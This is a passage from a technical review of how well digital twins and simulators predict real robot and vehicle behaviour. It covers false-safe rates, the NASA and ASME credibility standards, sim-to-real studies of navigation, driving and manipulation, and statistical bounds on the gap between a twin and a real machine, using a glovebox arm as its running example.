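The correlation is 1 and the mean maximum rank violation is 0, but the twin overstates every success rate by 20 percentage points. A developer can rely on it to choose the best controller, E, but it would mislead an operator who wants to know how often E fails. E fails in 30% of real tasks and only 10% of simulated ones, so at 50 tasks a day the operator would expect 5 failures and get 15.

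If D and E swapped their real success rates, the correlation would fall to 0.9. The rank violation would be 10 points each for D and E and 0 for the others, a mean of 4 points. The developer would still choose E and so lose 10 points of real success.

Keeping the original twin and subtracting 20 points from its predictions is a form of calibration, so the developer would have to validate the correction on controllers that were not among the five. The real success rates are also uncertain. If each came from 20 trials, the sampling error on a rate of 50% would be about 22 points either way, and the perfect ranking might be due to chance.

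### The false-safe rate

Success rates do not reveal whether the twin and the robot fail in the same scenarios. To find out, engineers need paired trials, in which they run the same scenario once in the twin and once on the real robot. They can measure dangerous forces on a mock-up with a dummy wall. Suppose that 200 paired trials give these verdicts:

| | Safe in reality | Unsafe in reality | Total |
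|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in the twin | 170 | 6 | 176 |
| Unsafe in the twin | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The verdicts agree in 180 of 200 trials, or 90%. A useless twin that reports every scenario as safe would be right in 184 trials, or 92%. When failures are rare, overall agreement mostly reflects how rare they are.

The false-safe rate is the share of all paired trials that gave a false-safe result, which here means the six in the first row:

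6 / 200 = 3%

The same six trials give two different error rates. Of the 176 scenarios that the twin classified as safe, 6 (3.4%) were unsafe in reality. Of the 16 scenarios that were unsafe in reality, the twin classified 6 (37.5%) as safe. A safety case should specify which rate it uses, because both are accurate but the first makes the twin look much more reliable.

Comparing only the overall failure rates would again be misleading. The robot fails in 12% of scenarios in the twin but in only 8% in reality, so the twin would seem to overestimate the risk.

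The developer can reduce false-safe results by applying a stricter limit in the twin, such as treating any force above 70 newtons as unsafe when the real wall can withstand 100, but this causes more false alarms. If the developer chooses the stricter limit after looking at these 200 trials, the trials have become calibration data, and the developer needs new trials to measure the resulting false-safe rate.

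### What the credibility standards demand

None of these measures has a universally acceptable value. Two American standards deal with this in different ways.

NASA wrote its standard in response to the investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Most of its 43 requirements are to record or report something, such as the model's assumptions, known defects or permissible uses. The standard has five factors for grading the model itself, including validation, and six more for grading the results from a particular use, including uncertainty. Each factor is graded from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. The middle column of the table summarises what a model needs for each validation grade, and the last column applies those criteria to the glovebox.

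| Grade | Evidence required | Glovebox equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The concept and specifications of the model suit the problem | Experts review the equations and assumptions |
| 2 | Some important outputs match a representative system | A similar arm in a laboratory |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over a significant part of its operating range | The actual arm in a mock-up |
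| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range | The actual arm in the active glovebox |

A developer could hardly reach grade 4 before deployment, because the robot would already need to have worked throughout its operating range in the active box. Grade 3 is a realistic target if the mock-up is good. The standard also allows comparison with a more detailed model, but only if that model meets the conditions for the same grade. If a fast radiation program agrees with a slower one, that therefore earns a high grade only if someone has validated the slower one well enough.

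NASA does not set a minimum grade. Each project sets its own thresholds and must report any shortfall to decision makers. It may even have no estimate of the uncertainty, as long as it says so clearly. A poor twin can therefore comply with the standard if its developers report its shortcomings. This suits the standard's purpose, which is to inform decision makers, but it means that compliance with NASA-STD-7009 is not evidence that a twin is accurate. NASA (2025) has since added guidance on AI models to the accompanying handbook.

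The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives more guidance on how much evidence is enough in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually known as V&V 40. The standard was written for medical devices. ASME (2026) now lists it as VVUQ 40, adding "UQ" for uncertainty quantification. The developer starts with a question about the device and defines the "context of use", the model's exact role in answering it. The developer then assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. A higher risk calls for more rigorous verification and validation.

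*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* shows how this works for metal plates that hold broken ribs together. The study considers two uses of a model, both with medium consequences if the decision is wrong. The model's influence on the decision is high in one use and medium in the other, so the first carries more risk. The team did the supporting work for both uses at the more rigorous level, but based each use's acceptance criterion on its own risk.

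The same reasoning applies to a glovebox. If engineers use the twin only to find faults and then check each one on a mock-up, its influence is low and modest validation is enough. If the twin provides the main evidence that the arm cannot breach the containment, its influence and the consequences are both high. A separate guard on joint speed would reduce the twin's influence and therefore the validation needed.

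V&V 40 also requires a judgement about applicability, meaning how relevant the validation is to the intended use. Even impeccable trials with an empty gripper may provide little evidence about handling a heavy can. According to *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, the factors to assess also include whether the model and the physical test had equivalent inputs. In a paired trial, for instance, the results could differ because a can on the real bench was a centimetre out of place, rather than because the twin's physics was wrong.

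The approach fits some twins better than others. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a similar framework, but for models based on physics or other first principles. A glovebox twin that uses a neural network to correct its simulated friction would fall at least partly outside that scope.

### Project Bluebird's airspace twin

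A more recent paper, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), sets out the argument and evidence that would justify trusting a twin built for testing AI. The twin simulates the upper airspace over England, and developers use it to train and test AI agents that give instructions to simulated aircraft. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built the twin.

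The argument has the format of a safety case, but its top claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy here means how closely the twin matches real data. Fidelity covers whether the twin includes everything relevant, in enough detail, and without physically implausible behaviour. Eleven claims, in four groups, support the top claim.

| Part of the twin | Compared with | What the team has to show |
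|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real airspace | The data are relevant and complete (claim 1) and of good quality (claim 2) |
| Virtual environment | The processed data | The twin represents the data correctly (3), replays real flights accurately (4) and generates realistic artificial scenarios (5) |
| Trajectory predictor | The replayed flights | It reproduces the training college's simulator (6), predicts real flights well on average (7) and estimates its own uncertainty correctly (8) |
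| AI agents | Mainly the standards for human controllers | The connection to the twin is reliable (9), and the agents' performance can be measured (10) and their plans explained (11) |

Each comparison starts where the previous one ended, so the team can trace an error to its source. For instance, the pipeline may record an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now", and the simulated aircraft would then descend too early even if the predictor were perfect. To correct this, the team looks for the pilot's actual delay in the radar data and relabels the instruction. The virtual environment also introduces errors, because it divides time into six-second steps and treats "speed greater than" as "speed equal to". The team can measure these errors before it tests any predictions, by comparing replayed flights with the original data. A glovebox team could likewise check its force recordings,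 then the twin's reconstruction of a recorded task, and only then the twin's predictions.

Keane and colleagues measure the predictor's error along the flight path, across it and vertically. They reset the simulated aircraft to its real position every six seconds in one test, and at each new instruction in another. Resetting shows where errors arise but stops them from accumulating, so these tests do not measure how far a long simulation would drift. At a minimum, the average predictions must be better than those of BADA, the standard industry model. They must also be accurate for each type of aircraft and manoeuvre, because a good overall average could hide poor predictions for one type.

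The predictor also has to reproduce the variation between flights, because controllers do not know an aircraft's exact weight or how quickly its pilot will respond. The team compared simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800 with real ones held out from training. For descent time, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, meaning that the proportions of real and simulated descents completed within any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds. Another test checks whether the predictor's 95% ranges contain the real value 95% of the time.

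The framework sets no pass mark for these distances, so it is hard to say whether 31.8 seconds is good enough. For now, the team checks whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions improve on old ones. BADA, the industry standard, provides a clear minimum for the average predictions, but a model that beats it may still not be accurate enough for a particular use. Other checks have firmer pass marks. The language model that generates artificial traffic must pass all of its basic benchmarks, and GPT-5 did so after receiving feedback on its mistakes. Messages between the agents and the twin should ideally arrive within one six-second radar cycle.

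Keane and colleagues describe the framework as a map of the evidence they still have to produce, and do not yet claim to have assured the twin. They leave safety out because the twin is currently for training and development. For operational use, they would expect stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of extreme errors instead of averages. A glovebox team would need all three from the start if its twin were to support a safety case.

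They also question their own assumption that one can assure the twin separately from the agents that use it. An agent and a twin together may behave in ways that tests of each alone would not predict, as happened with the swinging gripper. If so, a developer who validates a glovebox twin with one controller will need new closed-loop trials for a different one.

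## How well results in simulation have predicted results on real machines

Validation measures how accurate one twin is. To learn how well simulation predicts reality more generally, researchers have run the same controllers in simulation and on real machines. Most of these experiments compare several controllers and report the correlation between simulated and real scores. Some also report the mean maximum rank violation, which is 0 when the simulator ranks the controllers in the same order as the real tests.

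### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine controllers that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point in a room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. The controllers, all trained in simulations of other buildings, each made 45 journeys in the real room and the same 45 in the simulated one. The real journeys took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

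At first, the team used almost the same simulator settings as a 2019 research competition. With these settings, all but one of the controllers reached the goal nearly every time in simulation. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. A developer who used this simulator to choose a controller would have done little better than choosing at random.

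Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Some controllers had learned during training to take shortcuts by sliding. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through an obstacle, so these routes looked shorter than any a real robot could take.

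The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation for success to 0.844. The team also scored efficiency from 0 to 1, giving a successful journey a lower score if the robot took a roundabout route. The correlation for this score rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of controllers in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The table gives average efficiency scores for the three controllers of each type.

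| What the controller receives | Reality | Original settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera readings | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Colour images | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

With the new settings, the simulator predicts the real performance of the first two types almost exactly. But its predictions are too low for the controllers that estimate depth, so it does not show that they work better in reality than the ones that use colour images directly. Depth estimation may work less well on images of a scanned room than on real images, in which case changing the physics would not help.

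The 0.844 correlation is also a calibration result, because the team chose the simulator settings that best fitted the same nine controllers and real journeys. Validating those settings would have required new controllers. Turning off sliding along walls is still easy to justify, since the real robot stops at walls, and *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted the same setting. Leaving out random movement error is harder to justify, because real wheels don't move a robot perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of these errors was unrealistic.

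### Dangerous scenarios replayed on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared how a single controller, the open-source self-driving system Apollo, performed across several scenarios, and measured safety directly. In every scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The team built a simulated copy of a test track in California and counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this limit left only 0.4 metres between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

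The team simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2% were unsafe. The team chose seven versions to repeat with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two were safe and surrounded by other safe ones. The 23 track runs gave these results:

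| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Unsafe in simulation | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 6 | 23 |

This is good evidence that a simulator can find real failures. Six of the 23 runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. If the team had picked scenarios at random and the track had matched the simulation, there would more likely than not have been no unsafe runs.

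The evidence about safe verdicts is much weaker. One false-safe result in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence, even if we treat the runs as independent. The error was also serious. The simulation predicted the car would stay 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but on the track it came within 1.94 metres. In two other runs of the same scenario, the closest distances were 6.36 and 5.73 metres, so a team that ran the scenario only once would probably have concluded that the simulation was accurate.

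Some similar scenarios were unsafe, which was a warning about this one. The predicted margin did not indicate a problem, because the simulated car kept further away in this scenario than in one of the two that the team considered robustly safe. A glovebox developer could check whether a slightly later grasp or a slightly heavier container makes a safe simulated run unsafe. If it does, that run is worth testing on the real robot. This is only a plausible rule of thumb, since it rests on one bad run in ten for scenarios near unsafe ones and none in five for the others.

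Some of the disagreement may have arisen because someone started the dummy by hand on the track, at the end of a countdown. To allow for this, the team simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. They measured the largest mismatch between two journeys on a scale that treats one metre as equal to one second. The simulated journeys differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units on average, and from one another by 1 to 4. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car on its own.

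The logs also show that, in the collision, the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the suspected cause was planning, with the software switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. A simulator can reproduce planning errors of this kind relatively easily, but a perception failure may depend on details of the sensor data.

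### Robot arms

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving past them, but Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) got good predictions in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* without trying to build exact copies of real workplaces. Their system, SIMPLER, puts a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matches the colours of the arm and the objects to the real ones. They also calibrated the simulated joints with recordings of the real arm.

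Researchers compared six controllers on one type of arm, using three kinds of task: picking up a drink can, moving one object close to another, and opening or closing a drawer. Each controller made 54 to 75 real attempts at each kind of task. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.924. Where simulation ranked a controller in the wrong order relative to others, the largest resulting gap in real success rate, averaged across controllers, was 5.6 percentage points (a mean maximum rank violation of 0.056). Measuring how closely a controller's outputs match recorded demonstrations is an easier way to compare controllers, but its correlation with real success was only 0.308.

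SIMPLER also predicted how changes in a table's appearance affect controllers. Unfamiliar patterns on the table reduced success rates by an average of 25% in reality and 24% in simulation. Plain tables in unfamiliar colours made little difference in either.

In another test, simulation revealed a weakness that the team then confirmed on a real robot. A controller called Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. A second controller was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive one. The test also shows how much a simulated success rate can depend on something as minor as the colour of the arm.

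SIMPLER's background photographs work only with fixed cameras, but many newer controllers also use a camera that moves with the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by reconstructing the whole scene in 3D. A user films the workplace for a few minutes. Software then reproduces its appearance with a form of Gaussian splatting and builds a solid mesh for collisions. A generative model creates 3D versions of loose objects from photographs. Building a new scene takes less than an hour, including under 20 minutes of human work.

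The team built simulated copies of six real scenes and compared four vision-language-action models, running each model 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy. They scored how far the robot got through the task. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. With only four models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation of 0.81 or more about one time in ten. Chance is much less likely to explain good results in all six scenes, although the same four models were tested in each.

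Jain and colleagues collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and briefly trained each controller on them before testing it in simulation. Without this training, the simulator did not rank the controllers reliably. They attribute the problem mainly to subtle visual differences from real scenes, such as missing shadows, because the errors persisted when they combined real motion with simulated images.

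Testing a retrained controller in the twin and the original on the real machine is a reasonable way to compare research models, but it complicates a safety argument, which requires testing the controller that the operator deploys. If the operator deploys the original version, the twin tests are evidence about a slightly different controller. A developer could deploy the retrained version instead, but would then have to run the real trials with that version too.

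### Video models as test environments

A neural network that generates video can replace both the physics engine and the graphics in a simulator. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots so that it could predict what a robot's cameras would show after a given sequence of movements. The controller uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the model then generates the images that follow.

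Researchers used a video model to predict how well eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot would perform on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They checked the predictions in more than 1,600 real trials over the whole study. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The researchers then used an image editor to add things the controllers had not encountered, such as soft toys, coloured cloths and new objects to pick up, and recreated the edited scenes in reality. For the best controller, the model correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to handle the most. The correlation between predicted and real results across these conditions was 0.86. The controllers were harder to compare on new objects because they all did badly.

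The safety tests used scenes where the danger depends on how the robot carries out an instruction. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the team set up both scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The results support using a video model to search for failures, since it can reveal real ones without endangering anyone. But Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many of the predicted accidents occurred in reality, or how many scenes that looked safe in the videos were unsafe with real props, so the results do not provide a false-safe rate.

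The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge success by watching the videos. The model was particularly poor at simulating contact with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. In a glovebox twin, such an error could hide a dropped sample or show one that did not exist. Eight seconds is also much too short to show a gripper's pads relaxing over a minute-long carry, even if the model had learned that they do.

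Other video models have done worse. Jain and colleagues tested their controllers in Ctrl-World, an openly available model, and found that it often generated impossible events when the robot touched objects. Its mean maximum rank violation was 0.22. The two studies used different robots, tasks and controllers, so they do not show how much better Veo is, but good results with one video model are not a reason to trust another.

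### When simulators disagree

Jain and colleagues' experiment also shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. They tested the same controllers in Libero, a popular set of simulated tasks designed by hand rather than copied from real scenes. Nearly all the controllers succeeded in 90 to 95% of attempts, even after the team had given Libero about ten times as much computing for training and testing as PolaRiS. On the real robot, they ranged from poor to good. A developer who had used only Libero would have concluded that they were about equally reliable.

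Some of that disagreement arises because Libero's tasks are not copies of the real ones. Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by rebuilding two of their SAPIEN tasks in a second simulator, Isaac Sim. Both versions predicted real-world success well. The team concluded that the choice of physics simulator was not critical for these tasks, which mostly involve rigid objects.

The agreement between SAPIEN and Isaac Sim is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the PhysX physics engine. One of PhysX's methods for calculating contacts let the simulated gripper's surfaces pass into the objects it was grasping, so Li and colleagues switched both simulators to another method. If they had not noticed the problem, the two simulators might have agreed on wrong results.

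A second simulator is less useful as a check if it shares errors with the first. In an invented example, a developer accepts a scenario as safe only if it passes in two simulators, each of which wrongly passes 40% of the scenarios that are unsafe in reality. If their errors are independent, both will pass 16% of the unsafe scenarios. If all the errors come from a physics engine they share, both will pass the same 40%, and the second simulator will catch no unsafe scenario that the first missed.

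Requiring two simulators to agree that a scenario is safe also increases false alarms. If each simulator wrongly reports 10% of safe scenarios as unsafe, and their errors are independent, the pair will raise false alarms in 19% of them. This is acceptable if the developer treats a disagreement as a reason to run a real trial, since at least one simulator must be wrong. Agreement between simulators can help developers decide which scenarios to try first on the mock-up, but they still need the mock-up trials.

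### Why rankings are easier to predict than success rates

In the experiments with robot arms, simulation mostly predicted the ranking of the controllers better than their actual success rates. Li and colleagues aimed to predict only the ranking, because they wanted a tool for choosing between designs. Even when they used their best match for colours and backgrounds, simulated and real success rates on the drawer tasks differed by about 14 percentage points. The success rates that Choromanski and colleagues predicted were consistently too low.

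A simulator error that affects every controller equally does not change their ranking. Jain and colleagues ranked controllers well even though they left many physical settings at the simulator's defaults and let users estimate objects' masses. Li and colleagues varied the mass of the can and the friction of the gripper. The controllers' success rates changed by up to 15%, but the simulated and real results remained strongly correlated. A good ranking is therefore little evidence that the simulated forces are right, and a claim about a cracked wall depends on those forces.

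Simulated rankings also look more accurate when the controllers differ a lot. Li and colleagues included one controller from the very beginning of its training, which almost any simulator should rank below a finished one. They warn that correlation depends on the range of scores, and they introduced the rank violation measure partly for this reason.

Kadian and colleagues' published scores show how strong this effect can be. With the new settings, the correlation between simulated and real efficiency across all nine controllers is 0.875. Among the four controllers that ranked second to fifth on the real robot, with real scores between 0.59 and 0.66, it is about zero. Each controller made 45 real journeys, so some of the differences between these four may be due to chance, and we cannot attribute the whole drop in correlation to the simulator. Still, a simulator with an excellent overall correlation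 may not help a developer decide whether a new controller is slightly better than the previous one.

Simulation can sometimes predict actual success rates. In Goel and colleagues' plug-insertion tests, simulated and real rates were within 10 percentage points for each of the three plugs. But the tests covered one narrow task, and the team knew the objects' exact shapes. The results with general-purpose arms are probably a better guide for a legacy glovebox full of unidentified waste.

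### Success is not the same as safety

Most of these experiments measured whether the robot finished its task. Kadian and colleagues allowed up to 40 collisions in a successful journey. That limit may be sensible for a light robot among cardboard boxes, but it would be unacceptable for an industrial arm beside a containment wall. The correlation of 0.844 between success in simulation and success on the real robot provides no evidence about how well the simulator predicts collisions.

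Fremont and colleagues' track tests come closest to what a safety case needs, because they checked both whether tests that were safe in simulation were safe on the track and whether unsafe ones were unsafe. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, gave each run of a four-legged robot a robustness score, which is also more useful than an average success rate. The score is negative if the robot breaks its specification and otherwise shows its margin. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, for example, the score could be the smallest distance between them.

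Akella and colleagues then searched for the test conditions where the simulated and real scores differed most, and used this gap to put a lower limit on the real robot's margin. Their procedure found gaps of different sizes in the different environments where the real robot walked. The gap measured in a clean mock-up of a glovebox may therefore differ from the gap in the active box.

Safety violations are harder to study than successes because they are rarer. The 20 real runs per scene in Jain and colleagues' experiment can be enough to tell a good controller from a bad one, but damage that occurs once in 200 tasks would usually not appear in them. To address this problem, Fremont and colleagues used the simulator to choose scenarios that were likely to go wrong.

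These experiments took place in laboratories and on a test track, not in radioactive workplaces, and the arms mostly handled rigid objects. Li and colleagues chose such objects because simulators can reproduce their physics reasonably well, and Jain and colleagues warn that soft materials and complex contacts remain difficult to simulate. Most of the evidence therefore does not cover gloves, cables or bags of waste. A glovebox developer could fill that gap by repeating the track experiment on a mock-up, using the twin to select both safe and unsafe scenarios with these materials. The developer could then run each scenario several times and record the peak force on a dummy wall.

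## Statistical bounds that carry from the twin to the robot

Suppose a developer has run some scenarios in both the twin and the mock-up, and many thousands more in the twin alone. The paired trials show how far the twin is from reality, and the developer can use them in two main ways to draw conclusions about the real robot from the other twin runs. To claim that an accident will not happen, the developer can find a limit on the gap, add errors of that size to the twin, and check that the robot still avoids the accident. To claim a success rate, the developer can estimate the twin's average error and correct for it.

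### A limit on the gap at each step

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compare a robot with a model of it over a single time step, which gives small errors little time to build up. The method works as follows:

1. Put the real robot in a randomly chosen state, such as a position and heading, and send it a randomly chosen command.
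2. Record its state one time step later, and have the model predict that state from the same starting point and command.
3. Measure the distance between the recorded and predicted states.
4. Repeat this N times, and call the largest distance Λ.
5. Add a disturbance of up to Λ to every time step of the model.
6. Run the controller in the disturbed model through many random scenarios, and accept it only if it stays safe in all of them.

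Let q be the probability that a new comparison, drawn in the same way, gives a gap larger than Λ. The theorem is that for any ε between 0 and 1,

P(q ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^N

The reasoning is the same as for a clean record of test runs. Λ is too low only if none of the 59 comparisons gives a gap in the largest 5%, and the chance of that is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that Λ covers at least 95% of steps drawn in the same way.

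The theorem holds even when the model is poor, but a poor model produces a large Λ, and the developer then has to find a controller that can tolerate large disturbances. The comparisons must also be independent, which takes care on a real machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that shared equipment, the same operator or continuous operation may make robot trials correlated. To reduce this problem, Akella and colleagues let each random command run for a while after the measurement, so that the robot was somewhere else before they sent it to the next random position.

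### From one step to a whole task

A limit that covers 95% of steps is weak evidence about a task with many steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a ten-second movement has 100 of them, and on average as many as five may exceed Λ. The arm could hit the window on any of those steps.

To cover the whole movement, the developer can use the union bound, which is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a total of 5% over 100 steps, each step can have a probability of at most 0.0005. The number of comparisons needed for 95% confidence is then

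N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 5,990

This is about 100 times as many comparisons as before. At ten seconds each, they would take about 17 hours on the mock-up, which is slow but practical. The union bound holds even if errors within a movement are related, for example because a worn joint lags on every step.

The developer could instead compare whole movements and record the largest gap in each. Then 59 comparisons would be enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of movements stay within the limit. But errors accumulate over a movement, and the simulated arm may even reach for a different can than the real one. The largest gap might then be half the width of the glovebox, and no controller could pass a test with disturbances that large.

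Comparing robustness scores avoids some of this difficulty, because two runs can follow different paths and have similar margins. When Akella and colleagues did this in their earlier tests, the score measured how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed. The lowest average score in simulation was 0.014, just above the pass mark of 0. The largest gap between simulated and real scores in the laboratory was 0.105. The real score could therefore be as low as

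0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091

This means that the simulation could not rule out failure. In its worst test, the real robot scored −0.045 and failed, probably because its battery lost voltage as it drained. A developer who looked only at the simulated score would have approved the robot. However, the calculation concerns average scores and assumes that scores vary smoothly with the commanded speed.

### Trials on two kinds of robot

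Akella and colleagues tried the one-step method on a four-legged robot and on a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. They represented both robots with the same crude model, which has only a position and a heading and takes commands for forward speed and turning rate. The controllers had to steer the robots around obstacles to a goal. In the Robotarium, three other robots were also moving about.

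| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to find Λ | 600 | 100 |
| Share of sampled steps that Λ covers, with 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Real runs with the accepted controller | 40 | 10 |
| Failures in those runs | 0 | 0 |

For the Robotarium, the team collected 2,400 comparisons. At least 99.5% of them had gaps no larger than the largest among the first 600, as the theorem predicts. Since the theorem is already proven, this result is mainly evidence that the team's samples were independent enough for it to apply.

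The team tested at least ten controllers for each robot before finding one that passed in the disturbed model. The final controllers are unlikely to have passed by luck, though, because the team also ran them in 20,000 random simulated scenarios, and the results agreed with the original claim that at least 99% of runs would be safe.

Both controllers then worked on the real robots in random layouts without further tuning. This is encouraging, given how little the model resembles a walking machine, but the real runs alone are weak evidence of safety. Forty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%. The case for these controllers depends mostly on the argument from the disturbed model, which has two weaknesses that the theorem does not cover.

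### Random disturbances and unrepresentative steps

The first weakness is that the disturbed model adds a random error at each step, drawn evenly from everything that Λ allows, while real errors are often systematic. Suppose Λ is 1 millimetre and a real arm drifts 1 millimetre to the left at every step. After 100 steps it is 100 millimetres off course, unless the controller corrects the drift. Random errors of up to 1 millimetre to the left or right mostly cancel out, and typically total only about 6 millimetres after 100 steps. A controller could easily pass the random test and still hit the wall in reality, although no single step exceeded the limit.

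The developer could test against the worst case that the limit permits by training an adversary to choose the disturbances, as in adaptive stress testing, or by calculating every position that the arm could reach. However, an adversary may not find the worst sequence of disturbances, and the calculation is difficult for an arm that has many joints and is controlled by a neural network. Akella and colleagues conclude only that a controller which does well in the disturbed model "should likely" do well on hardware.

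The other weakness is that the theorem covers only steps drawn the same way as the sample, but in a real task the controller chooses the steps. The team drew positions and commands evenly from the whole permitted range, which in a glovebox would produce mostly free movement through empty space. If the arm touches something in only 1% of steps drawn this way, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 59 contains no contact and Λ describes only free movement. Λ would still cover 99% of steps drawn this way. But if the arm spends 30% of a real task touching cans and cables, almost a third of its steps may exceed the limit.

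The developer can fix this by sampling from real runs of the controller on the mock-up, taking one randomly chosen step from each run to keep the comparisons independent. Each comparison is then much more expensive because it needs its own run, and the limit applies only to that controller.

A larger sample would probably include some contacts. If contact can produce a gap of 3 millimetres, Λ is at least 3 millimetres everywhere, so the twin adds errors of that size even in open space, where the real arm may be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre. A good controller may then fail the test.

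### Limits that vary with the situation

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces the single number with a function γ(x, u) that gives a separate limit for each state x and command u. In principle, a glovebox developer could use it to set a small error limit in open space and a larger one near the cans. The method also allows for randomness, meaning that the same command from the same state can have different results.

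The team compared a simple mathematical model of a robot with a more detailed simulator. They chose a grid of starting states fine enough that every possible state was close to one on the grid. From each grid state, they ran the simulator 1,000 times with each command and compared the average result with the model's prediction. They then used an optimisation program to find the lowest function of a chosen form that stayed above all the differences. Finally, they raised this upper limit to allow for chance variation in the averages and for the states between grid points.

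These allowances assume that the variance of the simulator's results has a known upper limit, which the team estimated from data and then increased for safety. They also assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the starting state can change the result only by a proportionate amount. This is reasonable for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but it describes contact poorly, because moving the gripper by a tenth of a millimetre can decide whether it catches the rim of a can. The continuity assumption is therefore weakest where a glovebox developer would most want the limit to vary.

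The main example is a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot, simulated in Gazebo. The team's previous method ignored randomness, and its controller collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. The new method had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The team also derives a 95.95% guarantee, but it covers only the average path. The average path can be safe when individual paths are not, for example if half the runs scrape an obstacle on the left and half scrape one on the right. The proof also calculates the probability for one state and command at a time, so it does not account for how risk accumulates over many steps. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence about individual runs, although only from one starting point.

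The example does not yet show the benefit of a varying limit on the robot's position error, because the part that depends on speed changes the limit by less than 1%. The published limit is 0.112 per step in each direction, while the model robot can travel at most 0.01 per step. Almost all of the limit consists of allowances rather than measured differences.

The study used no real robot, which is a more basic limitation for safety evidence. Sangeerth and colleagues measure the gap between two pieces of software and assume that the more detailed one is close to reality. They plan to use real data in future work. Until somebody does, a glovebox developer would still have to justify that assumption separately, through physical validation.

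### Correcting the twin's average

If the developer wants to know how often the robot finishes its task, or how often it will trip a guard, a limit on the worst gap is more than they need. They can instead estimate the average result in reality as

estimate = average of all the twin runs + average of (real result − twin result) over the paired trials

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the twin's bias. The general method is prediction-powered inference, which combines many easily produced predictions with a small number of trustworthy measurements. For example, astronomers can have software classify a huge set of galaxies, then use a few hundred human classifications to correct the totals.

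Suppose that a controller succeeds in 90% of 10,000 twin runs, and that 100 paired trials give these results:

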